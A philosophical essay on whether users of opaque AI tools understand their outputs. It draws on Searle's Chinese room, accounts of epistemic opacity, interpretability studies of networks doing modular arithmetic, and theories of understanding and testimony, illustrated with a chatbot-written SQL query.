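# Opaque AI tools and whether their users understand the output

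## Searle's room and learned programs

AI models now produce translations, computer code, mathematical proofs and medical opinions for people who could not have produced them and often cannot check them. An English speaker who needs to write to a supplier in China might type her message into a chatbot, ask for a Chinese version and send the result without being able to read it. If the translation is good, the supplier will answer her as he would anyone who writes Chinese. She knows what she wanted to tell him but not whether the Chinese text means that, and if he asked why she had chosen a particular word, she would have to ask the chatbot.

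She is a user, meaning a person who asks an AI tool for an output and then believes it, acts on it or passes it on. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) described a somewhat similar figure, a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle's example is still the obvious place to start, provided one remembers that he devised it for a dispute about computers, not about the people who use them.

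### The man in the room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) disputes a claim about software that Roger Schank and his colleagues had built at Yale. A story might describe a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader will answer that he did not. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle called this position strong AI. He did not object to what he called weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

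Searle tested the strong claim by imagining that he did the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese; he is not even sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. Finally they hand him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which shapes. He can follow the rules by looking only at the shapes. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call his replies answers, and the English rules the program.

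With practice, the man gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. Searle also has the same people give the man stories and questions in English, a detail that retellings often drop. His answers in both languages look equally good from outside, but he answers the English questions because he understands the stories, and the Chinese ones by copying out shapes. Because the same man gives both sets of answers, a difference in intelligence or effort cannot explain why he understands only the English ones.

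Searle thought it obvious that the man (the room operator, from here on) understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that the room operator lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either, or at least not because of the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning into two premises and a conclusion, which come to this:

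1. If strong AI is true, some program for Chinese has the property that whatever runs it comes to understand Chinese by running it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject a premise or dispute what "whatever runs it" refers to. The best-known objection, the systems reply, does the latter. It holds that the man is only one part of what runs the program, and that the whole system may understand even if he does not.

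Searle claimed that running a program is never sufficient for understanding, whatever the program. He still accepted that machines can think, because he held that brains are machines and that they think. In 1984 he gave a more general argument for his claim. Programs work on symbols purely by their form (syntax), minds have contents that mean something (semantics), and form alone does not produce meaning, so programs alone do not produce minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the room supports the premise that form alone does not produce meaning in this version of the argument.

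Critics also told Searle that understanding has degrees and kinds, an objection that anyone who reuses his example will face. He agreed, saying that he understood stories in English, stories in French less well, German ones even less, and Chinese ones not at all. His argument needed only the two ends of that scale, which was fair against strong AI but gave him little reason to examine the middle, where a person understands some of what she is handling and misses the rest. When he asked what he had in the English case and lacked in the Chinese one, his first answer was just that he knew what the English sentences meant.

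### Turing's paper machine

The idea of a person carrying out a program by hand predates Searle's room. In a 1948 report called "Intelligent Machinery", the British mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language as a series of simple steps for a person to carry out with pencil and paper. He wrote one that played chess. Its operator follows the steps and writes down a string such as "N–QB7", which a chess player would read as a knight's move. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the operator need not know that the strings have anything to do with chess, so a person who had never heard of the game could produce a decent sequence of moves.

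Turing had seen something close to this in practice. During the Second World War he wrote English-language procedures for the clerks, then called "computers", who worked on German ciphers. The clerks did not need to know what the procedures were for. The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov used the same idea in his 1961 story "The Game", in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to one another according to instructions. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

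These examples make a limited point about people, which I see no good reason to dispute. Someone can reliably produce correct results in a subject without understanding it, or knowing that it exists, if somebody else has supplied good enough instructions.

### Programs that nobody wrote

In all of these cases, a person wrote the instructions. The chatbot that translated the message to the supplier is instead a learned program. Its behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusted, and no programmer wrote rules for translating English into Chinese.

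For example, suppose an engineer wants a program that converts yards to feet, but supplies only examples of correct answers. The program multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*, which starts at 1. Given 2 yards, it outputs 2, but the right answer is 6. The training procedure measures the error as the square of the gap, (2*w* − 6)², and calculates the slope of that error with respect to *w*, which is 4(2*w* − 6). When *w* is 1, the slope is −16, and the minus sign means that increasing *w* slightly would reduce the error. The procedure therefore increases *w* by a small step, say 0.05 times 16, to 1.8. Repeating this with the same example moves *w* to 2.28, then to about 2.57, and after more rounds it settles very close to 3. The finished program converts any length correctly, although nobody wrote into it that a yard is three feet.

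A language model is the same kind of thing on a vastly larger scale. It turns text into lists of numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition (with some simple operations in between), and ends with a probability for every piece of text that might come next. In training, the right answer is the piece that did come next in the training text. The procedure adjusts all the weights at once to make that piece slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of writing. Developers usually add further training on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that people design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that result.

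In the yards program, anyone can read the rule from the finished weight. This no longer works with billions of weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper on the type of network behind most chatbots, gives one reason: the network's neurons, small units that each combine many weighted inputs, become active in patterns that do not match concepts people use.

Researchers can sometimes recover a rule that a model has learned. OpenAI trained small models on computer code and forced most of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. One task was to end a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers found a small group of connections that detects the opening mark and copies it to the end. This group still did the task when they removed the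 rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the group. This is a very clear case of a working rule that nobody wrote, but the rule is very simple and the model was built to be readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that setting more weights to zero makes a model of a given size easier to interpret but less capable, and that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

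Turing (1950) foresaw the general situation in the paper that proposed his test for machine intelligence. He estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write by hand a program that could pass, and suggested building a simpler "child" machine and teaching it. He observed that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even if able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

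### What the rule book has that the weights lack

Searle's rule book belongs on the ordinary side of Turing's contrast because people wrote it and the man in the room can read it. Both facts need a closer look before anyone compares the room with a chatbot.

The authors matter because they can explain. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects Searle's view that form cannot yield meaning, but his remark about the book holds whichever side one takes: the story supplies the rule book ready-made, and nobody asks where it came from. Someone had to understand Chinese in order to write it. Choi adds that the book cannot simply list questions with their answers, because a Chinese speaker may ask for the product of any two numbers and a finite book cannot list every pair. At least for arithmetic, then, it must contain general methods, and a person who writes down a general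 method can normally say why it works. (Choi extends the point to conversation at large, where it seems plausible but is no longer a proof.)

A learned program has no author who used a knowledge of Chinese to write its rules. The people whose Chinese sentences went into the training text understood the language, but they were writing letters and news reports, not instructions for a machine. The engineers wrote the training procedure, which they could have done without knowing any Chinese. Schank's hand-built program produced a sentence or two about restaurants and could rarely surprise the people who made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with language models, which can write many paragraphs telling their own coders things they didn't know.

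The man in Searle's room can read each instruction well enough to obey it, but the book does not tell him what a symbol means or why a rule leads to a sensible answer. In principle, he could run a learned program in the same way. Someone would print out the weights, with English instructions for the arithmetic, and he would do the calculations by hand. Searle's argument does not rule this out, since he allowed the room any formal program. One pass through a model with a billion weights takes roughly a billion multiplications, so at one per second the man would need about thirty-two years to produce each piece of a word. He would understand each step of the arithmetic but would still learn no Chinese.

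So I think the main difference is outside the room, in what the builders can explain. If Searle's man left the room, he could ask the programmers why a given rule was there, and they could tell him. If he had been multiplying a model's weights instead, its engineers could almost never tell him why it uses a particular number, except that training put it there.

### Whose understanding?

People often confuse whether a machine understands with whether its user understands the output. Searle's example makes this easy to do because he put a person in the machine's place. The room operator does the computer's work, so his failure to understand the Chinese is evidence about what computers fail to understand. The woman writing to her supplier is using a program, not carrying out its steps herself.

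Ordinary cases show that whether a tool understands its output is a separate question from whether its user does. A diplomat who speaks through a human interpreter may understand none of the Chinese, although the interpreter understands all of it. An accountant may understand a sum done on an adding machine, which in Searle's view understands "exactly nothing". If someone proved that chatbots understand Chinese, the woman might have better grounds for trusting her own message, but she would still be unable to read it.

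The debate over the Chinese room has mostly been about whether the machine understands. Many of Searle's critics agree that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but argue that something other than him does. Only some hold that he might understand it, perhaps without being aware of it. Because so many on both sides accept that he does not, neither side has had much reason to ask what he would have to learn, and how much of it, to understand his own answers.

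Those are the questions that matter for the user of an AI tool, and the subject from here on is her understanding. Whether the machine understands comes up only where it would change the answer about her.

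## What is opaque in a trained model, and to whom

The woman who sent her supplier a Chinese message did not know what it meant, how the chatbot had produced it, or which version of the chatbot had answered her. The company that runs the chatbot knows the version and could easily hire someone who reads Chinese, but it only partly knows how the model arrived at the message. Philosophers use "opacity" to mean ignorance of how a process reaches its result, and the word is of little use unless we specify who is ignorant of what.

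### Humphreys's definition and three machines

Discussions of opacity usually start with two definitions that the philosopher Paul Humphreys devised for computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether she should accept the result. The process is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

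On this definition, a process is opaque to anyone who does not know every relevant element of it, so a small gap in knowledge counts the same as total ignorance. Humphreys notes in a footnote that one could also define partial and full opacity, but he leaves that to the reader. Whether a process is opaque also depends on which elements count as relevant, and he adds that this varies with the kind of process. One mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

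A pocket calculator is opaque to nearly everyone who owns one, because few people could describe how its circuits turn 17 × 23 into 391. But it is not essentially opaque, because nothing in human nature stops them from finding out. An engineer can draw the circuit, and a child can do the multiplication on paper. An owner might even deny that the calculator is opaque to her, because the circuits are irrelevant as long as she understands multiplication and knows that the device does it correctly. Humphreys calls it a long-standing issue whether the user of an instrument needs to know what happens between input and output.

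A weather simulation starts from equations that physicists wrote down and can defend. The computer then repeatedly calculates how the air in each small region affects the air next to it. Humphreys holds that no human can examine and justify every element of a computation like this, which would make it essentially opaque to all of us. One of his reasons is that the computer runs too fast to follow. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that this is true of even the simplest calculation on a modern computer, yet a person can inspect the records afterwards. The real obstacle is the length of the program, since checking every step of a long one could take more than a lifetime.

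A complete record might not help much. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Climate modellers have a further problem because they keep adding local fixes ("kludges") that make the program work but have no basis in theory. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes Eric Winsberg as saying that modellers do not always fully understand which features account for a climate model's successes and failures. Still, a forecaster can explain a good deal about why rain is coming because she knows the physics in the simulation.

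A language model is as unwieldy as the weather simulation but has no such equations behind it. If the relevant elements are the individual multiplications, a large model is essentially opaque to any human, because the man in Searle's room could not work through one pass by hand in a lifetime. If they are instead the general rules that training produced, nobody can say in advance whether a person could know them, because that depends on what the rules turn out to be and may differ between models.

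Durán and Formanek try to make the definition more specific by replacing the relevant elements with the steps of a justification. In their version, a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all of those steps. Müller (2025) prefers this version in *Deep opacity in AI*. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers both this version and the original definition too narrow.

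### Secrecy, skill and scale

Humphreys defined opacity as a lack of knowledge but did not sort its causes. In 2016, Jenna Burrell identified three causes of opacity in machine learning, and most writers still start from them. Doboszewski and Elder list them as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Burrell described the last as a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in Creel). Training does not favour weights arranged in a way that a person could follow.

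COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again, is opaque to defendants because the company that owns it keeps its workings secret. According to Cynthia Rudin, as reported by Doboszewski and Elder, its documentation suggests that the method is not too complicated to understand. Müller calls this kind of opacity shallow, because whoever runs the system could find the reasons for its output and disclose them. A bank that tells a customer "the system has decided" may also be able to find and disclose the reasons.

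Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and asks what remains opaque to competent people with full access, so her distinctions in effect divide up Burrell's third cause. Someone has functional transparency if they know the algorithm, the general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. They have structural transparency if they know how the code carries out that algorithm. Cosmologists lacked this when two standard software packages meant to calculate the same quantity gave slightly different results. Comparing the packages exposed coding errors that the field had not known about. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody would find that error by studying the algorithm or the code.

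Creel reads Humphreys as holding that anyone who can break a program down into acceptable steps will understand its algorithm as a result. She disagrees, and neural networks support her view. A person can trace how every neuron in a small network responds to a picture, and so predict the network's answer, without knowing why it sorts pictures as it does or how much any neuron contributed. The operator in Searle's Chinese room is an extreme example, because he performs every step of the run himself and does not know what any of it is for.

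For a commercial chatbot whose weights the company keeps to itself, Burrell's causes and Creel's levels combine like this:

| What a person may not know | User | Developer | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company secrets, such as the weights and the training data | Does not know | Knows | Publication |
| Facts that take technical skill to read | Usually does not know | Knows | Study, or expert help |
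| The rule that training produced (algorithm) | Does not know | Knows fragments | Research on the model's internals |
| How the network's parts carry out that rule (code) | Does not know | Knows the arithmetic, rarely what each part contributes | The same research |
| What happened in one exchange (run) | Sees only the question and the answer | Can record every number | Records that the user can obtain and read |

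No one, including outside experts, knows the rule a trained model has learned or what each part of the model contributes to it. Some companies publish their models' weights, which ends one kind of secrecy. But this doesn't help users without technical skill, and it leaves users who have that skill in the same position as the developers, who don't know the rule either.

### Training, representation and updates

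Since Burrell and Creel wrote, philosophers have distinguished several kinds of opacity that the phrase "black box" covers. One distinction is between not understanding a finished network and not understanding the training that produced it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call the second problem "learning opacity". Even designers face it, although they can record every weight at every moment of training.

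A program with a single weight, like the one that converts yards to feet, does not have this problem. Its weight settles at 3 wherever it starts, and a line of algebra shows why. Stein and Raidl compare large networks to complex systems in nature, where a small difference at the start can grow into a big one, as when a ball on the ridge of a roof rolls down one side or the other. The outcome of training a network depends on the starting weights and the training data, and every adjustment affects the next. They conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a network without these properties would no longer learn in the way networks do. That is plausible about the course of training, but people might still be able to understand the finished network even if they cannot explain how training produced it.

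To understand a trained network, someone has to work out what its internal numbers represent. Humphreys, in later work, called this difficulty representational opacity. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) explains Humphreys's two reasons for expecting it. The representations are implicit, so someone has to infer what they refer to, often without any known method. They are also distributed, meaning that many units together represent one feature and each unit helps represent many features. Nobody can therefore point to a unit and say what it stands for, whereas they can point to the variable for temperature in a weather program. This makes some errors hard to anticipate. A network may classify medical images as "cancer" or "non-cancer" using a non-medical detail that happens to appear in them, and score very well until it is given images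 without that detail.

Ratti thinks Humphreys overstated the harm. Biologists who want to know the mechanism of a cancer (which entities act on which, and in what order) cannot get it from such a model. But biologists who want to sort tumours into molecular types can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing what the units represent. This is a fair reply, and it shows again that the relevant elements depend on what a person is trying to do. It is less helpful to someone without independent measurements, such as a user who cannot read the language of her own message.

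A person can also lose knowledge she once had. Someone who has used a tool for months learns when it tends to go wrong. Then the developer replaces the model, and the same question gets a different answer. Hatherley calls this update opacity, meaning that even an expert cannot tell on inspection why the current version gives a different output from the previous one. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) traces it to three failures. Nobody may have recorded the change in a usable form, the user may not have access to the record, or she may be unable to use it. For example, a doctor treating an emergency has no time to read technical notes about the latest version. Two hospitals can even get different results from what appears to be the same system because they updated it at different times.

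Announcing every change would overwhelm users with notices, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling them only about changes big enough to affect how much they should rely on the system. A chatbot's wording also usually depends partly on chance, so a user who gets a different answer to the same question often cannot tell whether the developer changed the model or the difference is due to chance.

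### A network that adds by turning

It is easiest to see how much an expert can learn from a model's internals when the model has one small job. One such job is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112, where 0 follows 112. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which is one full turn plus 17, so the answer is 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, on sums of this kind. They gave the networks examples but no method for working out the answers. The trained weights would look like noise to anyone who printed them out.

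The researchers found that the network converts addition into rotation about a circle. In outline, it works as follows:

1. It picks a whole number *k* and represents the first number, *a*, by the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/113. It does the same for the second number, *b*.
2. It combines these values using a trigonometric identity, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and the matching one for sines. This gives the cosine and sine of 2π*k*(*a* + *b*)/113, as if someone had turned a dial by the first angle and then by the second.
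3. For each possible answer *c* from 0 to 112, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).
4. It repeats this for several values of *k*, called frequencies, adds up the results, and gives the *c* with the highest total as its answer.

If *a* = 50 and *b* = 80, then *a* + *b* − *c* is exactly 113 when *c* is 17. Every term is then the cosine of a whole number of turns, which is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. For any other *c*, the difference is not a multiple of 113, and because 113 is prime, multiplying the difference by a *k* between 1 and 112 cannot produce a multiple of 113. Every term is then below 1, so the total is highest when *c* is 17.

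A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin could be tiny. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998. If a network instead used the frequencies 14, 35 and 41, the right answer would score 3 and 18 would score about −0.31. Some wrong answers would score higher than that (33 gets about 2.30), but none can reach 3.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by examining the weights and intermediate values, and by removing particular frequencies from the computation. Their result also explained grokking, in which networks like these first memorise their examples and fail on new sums, then much later suddenly begin to get new sums right. Once Nanda and colleagues knew what mechanism to look for, they could trace how it developed during training. It built up gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and the memorising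 parts faded afterwards. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, places the sudden improvement in that final phase. Knowledge of the finished network therefore also reduced learning opacity, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to show that reading a network can reveal how it learned as well as what it computes.

Later researchers kept the circle but qualified the account in other ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the original transformers used between three and eight frequencies, and that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. Simpler networks used half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the clock, which would be 56 for a clock of 113. The paper looks for one abstract algorithm behind these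 variants. Whether or not it finds one, two networks can reach identical answers in different ways, so someone who understands one network cannot assume that she understands the other. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same kind of periodic pattern in an image-generating network that does the addition on pictures.

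Networks that multiply seemed at first to be much harder to interpret than networks that add. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) called exact analysis of modular operations other than addition challenging, and networks that multiplied appeared to use all the frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that appearance to researchers' use of a mathematical transform that suits addition. With the transform that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the analysis shows that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

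Arithmetic on a seven-hour clock, or modulo 7, shows how adding exponents can replace multiplication. The first six powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 in the list. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 is 5 more than 7. The multiplying networks were no simpler in 2026 than in 2024, but the people studying them had found a better way to look at them.

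### How far such reading reaches in 2026

All of these detailed readings are of small networks that each do one thing. The researchers also knew the exact right answers and could use established mathematics to work out which patterns to look for, yet they were still wrong for a time about multiplication. A chatbot uses the same weights to write Chinese, correct code and discuss symptoms, and for most of these tasks nobody has an exact theory of which patterns to look for.

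Researchers have identified some of the mechanisms in larger language models, such as combinations of units that respond to a particular topic, and they can test a mechanism by switching it off. Each one explains only part of an answer. OpenAI has built models that are easier to understand because most of their weights are zero, but in late 2025 these were still far smaller than the largest chatbots. Stein and Raidl wrote in 2026 that we do not know the reasons for the predictions of machine-learning systems. Developers therefore generally cannot explain step by step why a large model gave a particular answer.

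Müller uses "deep opacity" only for opacity that no expert could ever remove. The addition network is good evidence that not all learned programs are deeply opaque, because specialists recovered a rule from it that nobody had written. It is weak evidence about chatbots, because nobody has shown whether they contain thousands of such rules, with exceptions, or no rule short enough for a person to hold in mind.

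The case shows that opacity comes in degrees, as San Pedro argues on more general grounds in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A few specialists now understand the addition network fairly well, but its weights are still meaningless to everyone else. Much of what a chatbot's user does not know could also be made known now. The company could announce its updates or publish its weights, and the user could learn how such models work, so only the rule the model has learned requires further research.

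Suppose that research succeeded completely and gave the woman a full, readable account of how the model composed her message. She would know why the model produced those characters, but she would still not know what she had told her supplier unless the account also taught her some Chinese.

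## What it means to understand an output

The woman who wrote to her supplier could not read her own message. Many users can read at least part of what an AI tool gives them, so it is harder to say what they are missing. A short piece of code is a useful example because it has few parts and either works or does not.

Suppose that in October 2026 the manager of a small office wants to know which customers have not paid last month's invoices. The firm keeps its invoices in a database, and she asks a chatbot for a query, an instruction that finds records there. The chatbot writes:

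```sql
SELECT invoice_no, customer, amount
FROM invoices
WHERE issued >= '2026-09-01'
  AND issued < '2026-10-01'
  AND paid_on IS NULL;
```

The first two lines fetch the number, customer and amount of each invoice in the invoices table. The next two limit the search to invoices issued in September. The last keeps only those whose paid_on field, meant for the payment date, is empty. The manager runs the query and gets 27 invoices.

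### Four things to understand

Someone who says they understand this query might mean that they know what its symbols stand for, that it is correct, why it is correct, or how the chatbot came to write it. A person can know any one of these without knowing the next.

A freelance programmer who has never worked for the firm can read every line and still not know whether the query finds last month's unpaid invoices, because that depends on how the office records payments and what the manager meant. The staff may record payments in another table and never fill in paid_on, in which case the query lists every September invoice, paid or not. Or the manager may have meant invoices that fell due in September, not ones issued then.

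The manager, however, can find out that the list is correct without finding out why. She might compare it with the folder where she keeps unpaid bills and find the same 27 invoices. Or the firm's database administrator, whom she has good reason to trust, might tell her that the query is right. In either case, she still could not explain why the query finds these invoices and no others. She can know that the list is correct without being able to read the query, so people do not have to acquire the four in order.

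The administrator understands why the query is correct because he can read it and knows that the staff enter a payment date when the money reaches the bank, not before. He does not know how the chatbot produced the query. Nobody could tell him in much detail, since even the developers know only fragments of the rules their model has learned.

Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, similarly separates understanding a representation, such as a theory, from understanding that something is so and understanding why it is so. She notes that many philosophers equate understanding *that* something is so with knowing it. She adds that we can understand a theory we believe to be false, such as Ptolemy's account of the planets. Likewise, the freelance programmer can understand the query while doubting that it works. Understanding how the chatbot produced the query also means understanding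 why something is so, but here the fact to explain is that the model wrote these lines and not others.

If the manager only wants a list of people to call, it may be reasonable for her to rely on the query once she knows it is correct. But she needs to understand why it is correct if she has to defend it to someone else, or keep using it while the office changes its procedures.

### Hills's six abilities

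Most philosophers say that a person who understands why something is so "grasps" the reasons for it. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, replaces this metaphor with a list of things the person can do. In her view, understanding why *p* is true takes more than knowing that *q* is the reason. You must also be able to treat *q* as the reason, which she breaks down into six abilities. *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd 2015) reproduces her list. In the office, *p* is that the query finds September's unpaid invoices, and *q* is that the dates let through only September's invoices and paid_on stays empty until a customer has paid.

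Each ability suggests a question for the manager:

| Ability | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | The administrator says that the query skips paid invoices because the staff enter a date when the money arrives. Which line does he mean? | The last one |
| Explain why *p* in her own words | How would you tell a new clerk why this query works? | "It goes through everything we billed in September and keeps whatever has no payment date" |
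| Conclude *p* from *q* | Given what the dates do, and that an empty paid_on means nobody has paid, what will the list contain? | September's unpaid invoices |
| Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons | What would you get if the last line kept the records where paid_on is not empty? | September's paid invoices |
| Given *p*, supply *q* | The list matches your folder. Why? | The reasons above, without a prompt |
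| Given a similar fact, supply the reason for it | A colleague's version lists September's paid invoices along with the unpaid ones. Why? | It probably lacks the last line |

The manager could explain the query to a clerk by rephrasing an explanation she had just read, but to say why the list matches the folder, she has to work out the explanation herself. The questions about altered queries are the hardest to answer from memory, because an explanation of the original query may not mention the alterations. She also has to answer all six questions without the chatbot, since it could probably give her good answers to pass on.

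Boyd quotes other accounts of grasping that suggest further questions. Stephen Grimm describes it as an ability to anticipate how a change in one part of a system would affect the others. So we might ask the manager what would make the query go wrong. A good answer is that if the firm started accepting payment in instalments, and staff entered a date on receiving the first one, half-paid invoices would vanish from the list even though nobody had changed the query. The philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks look for the ability to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who understands this query will expect September's list to get shorter as customers pay, and will be suspicious if it grows.

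Many philosophers have concluded from lists like Hills's that understanding is a kind of know-how, like being able to swim. Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that the abilities involved are ordinary cognitive ones, the kind people already have when they know a fact. This disagreement does not affect the test, because Sullivan accepts that understanding why something is so partly means being able to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions.

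However, six good answers about one query are a small sample. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) define a subject by the questions someone might ask about it and how likely each question is. A person or machine understands the subject if its average score reaches a pass mark, say 0.7 out of 1, and "ridiculous" answers, which score 0, are extremely rare, say fewer than one in a thousand. "I don't know" can score well when it is the right thing to say.

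An examiner who asked random questions would need about 3,000 answers without a ridiculous one to be 95% confident that the true rate of ridiculous answers was below one in a thousand. Nobody will ask an office manager that many questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham show that explanations can reduce the number, because an explanation implies answers to many similar questions. If the manager says that the query treats an invoice as unpaid whenever its payment date is empty, she has in effect answered a question about every invoice in the database. This is a good practical reason to ask people for explanations, whether or not understanding is anything more than good performance.

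All these tests also need an examiner who knows the right answers. Suppose that the staff never fill in paid_on, but the chatbot has told the manager that they do. She could explain the query fluently, apply her explanation to altered queries and be wrong every time. Hills would deny that she understands why the query finds unpaid invoices, because it doesn't. Searle says in a footnote that "understanding" implies both having the relevant mental states and their being true or successful, although his argument needed only the mental states. Linda Zagzebski thinks that a person can understand something without having the truth about it. She may be right about some uses of the word, but Hills's stricter sense is the useful one for an output that people will act on, because the manager would feel that she understood and still telephone customers who had paid.

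### Learning from an explanation

If the manager cannot answer the questions, she can ask the administrator or the chatbot for an explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation can give her understanding. They discuss this as a question about testimony, their term for anything we learn because someone tells us.

Epistemologists mostly agree that testimony can give us knowledge. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, which Duncan Pritchard also uses, a visitor arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the area and tells her. The visitor now knows the way too, although she is right mainly because of what the passer-by knew.

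Pritchard imagines that his house burns down because of faulty wiring and his young son asks why. If he tells the boy that faulty wiring caused the fire, the boy knows the cause. But the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down. Zagzebski concludes that one person cannot give another understanding in the way that the passer-by gave directions. A good teacher can recreate the conditions that produce it, but "the person's own mind has to do the 'work'". One explanation, based on Hills's list, is that understanding involves abilities, and hearing a sentence normally gives us only information. Malfatti gives the example of a footballer on the bench, who can believe all of the coach's advice about penalties but will not learn to score until he gets up and kicks the ball.

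There is a more exact way to describe what the boy lacks. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds on a logic in which someone knows why a fact *φ* holds if there is an explanation *t* such that she knows that *t* explains *φ*. To understand why *φ* holds, she needs a further explanation *s* of how *t* explains *φ*. In simplified notation:

- knowing why: ∃*t* K(*t* : *φ*)
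- understanding why: ∃*t* ∃*s* K(*s* : (*t* : *φ*))

Here K means "she knows that", ∃ means "there is", and the colon means "explains". The boy has *t*, the faulty wiring, but not *s*, which would be something like the fact that bad wires can get hot enough to set wood alight. If the administrator tells the manager only that the query works because of its last line, the manager has *t* but still needs to know that the staff enter a payment date when, and only when, the money arrives.

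If this is the boy's problem, testimony may be able to solve it. His father could add that a bad wire can get very hot, and a child who has seen hot things burn might then understand. Boyd argues more generally that testimony can give understanding. A hearer has to make sense of the words herself even to gain knowledge from testimony, and sometimes this is also enough for understanding. Anyone who has seen a video game, for example, will understand how to play Pong on hearing that you move the paddle to hit the square. In other cases, only a hearer with the right background will understand. An experienced boxer may understand how to fight a left-handed opponent as soon as she hears that the only difference is having to counter the left hand instead of the right. She can fit this into skills she already has, while a beginner would have to practise.

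The same thing happens in the office. Suppose someone mentions that since August, staff have entered the payment date when the first instalment arrives. The administrator understands at once why September's list is too short, but the manager learns only that there is some problem with instalments.

Zagzebski could reply that the administrator still had to reach the understanding through their own thinking. Boyd would agree, but add that the same is true when the visitor in Chicago forms a belief about the Sears Tower. The two sides therefore differ less than it first appears, since both think that explanations can help but that hearing one is not always enough. Ordinary teaching supports Boyd's view. John Greco points out that history lectures, or a biology course without laboratory work, consist largely of telling, so it would be hard to explain how students learn from them if understanding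 could not be passed on in this way. Walters (2025), in *Transmitting Understanding*, also defends the view that understanding can pass from one person to another, and argues that people have different intuitions about the process because it has three stages.

Boyd seems to be right about prepared hearers, but people often ask an AI tool for an output because they could not have produced it themselves, and such users are likely to be poorly prepared for a short explanation of it. A chatbot can explain at length and answer follow-up questions, but the manager would have to spend time on this, and she may have asked for the query to save time.

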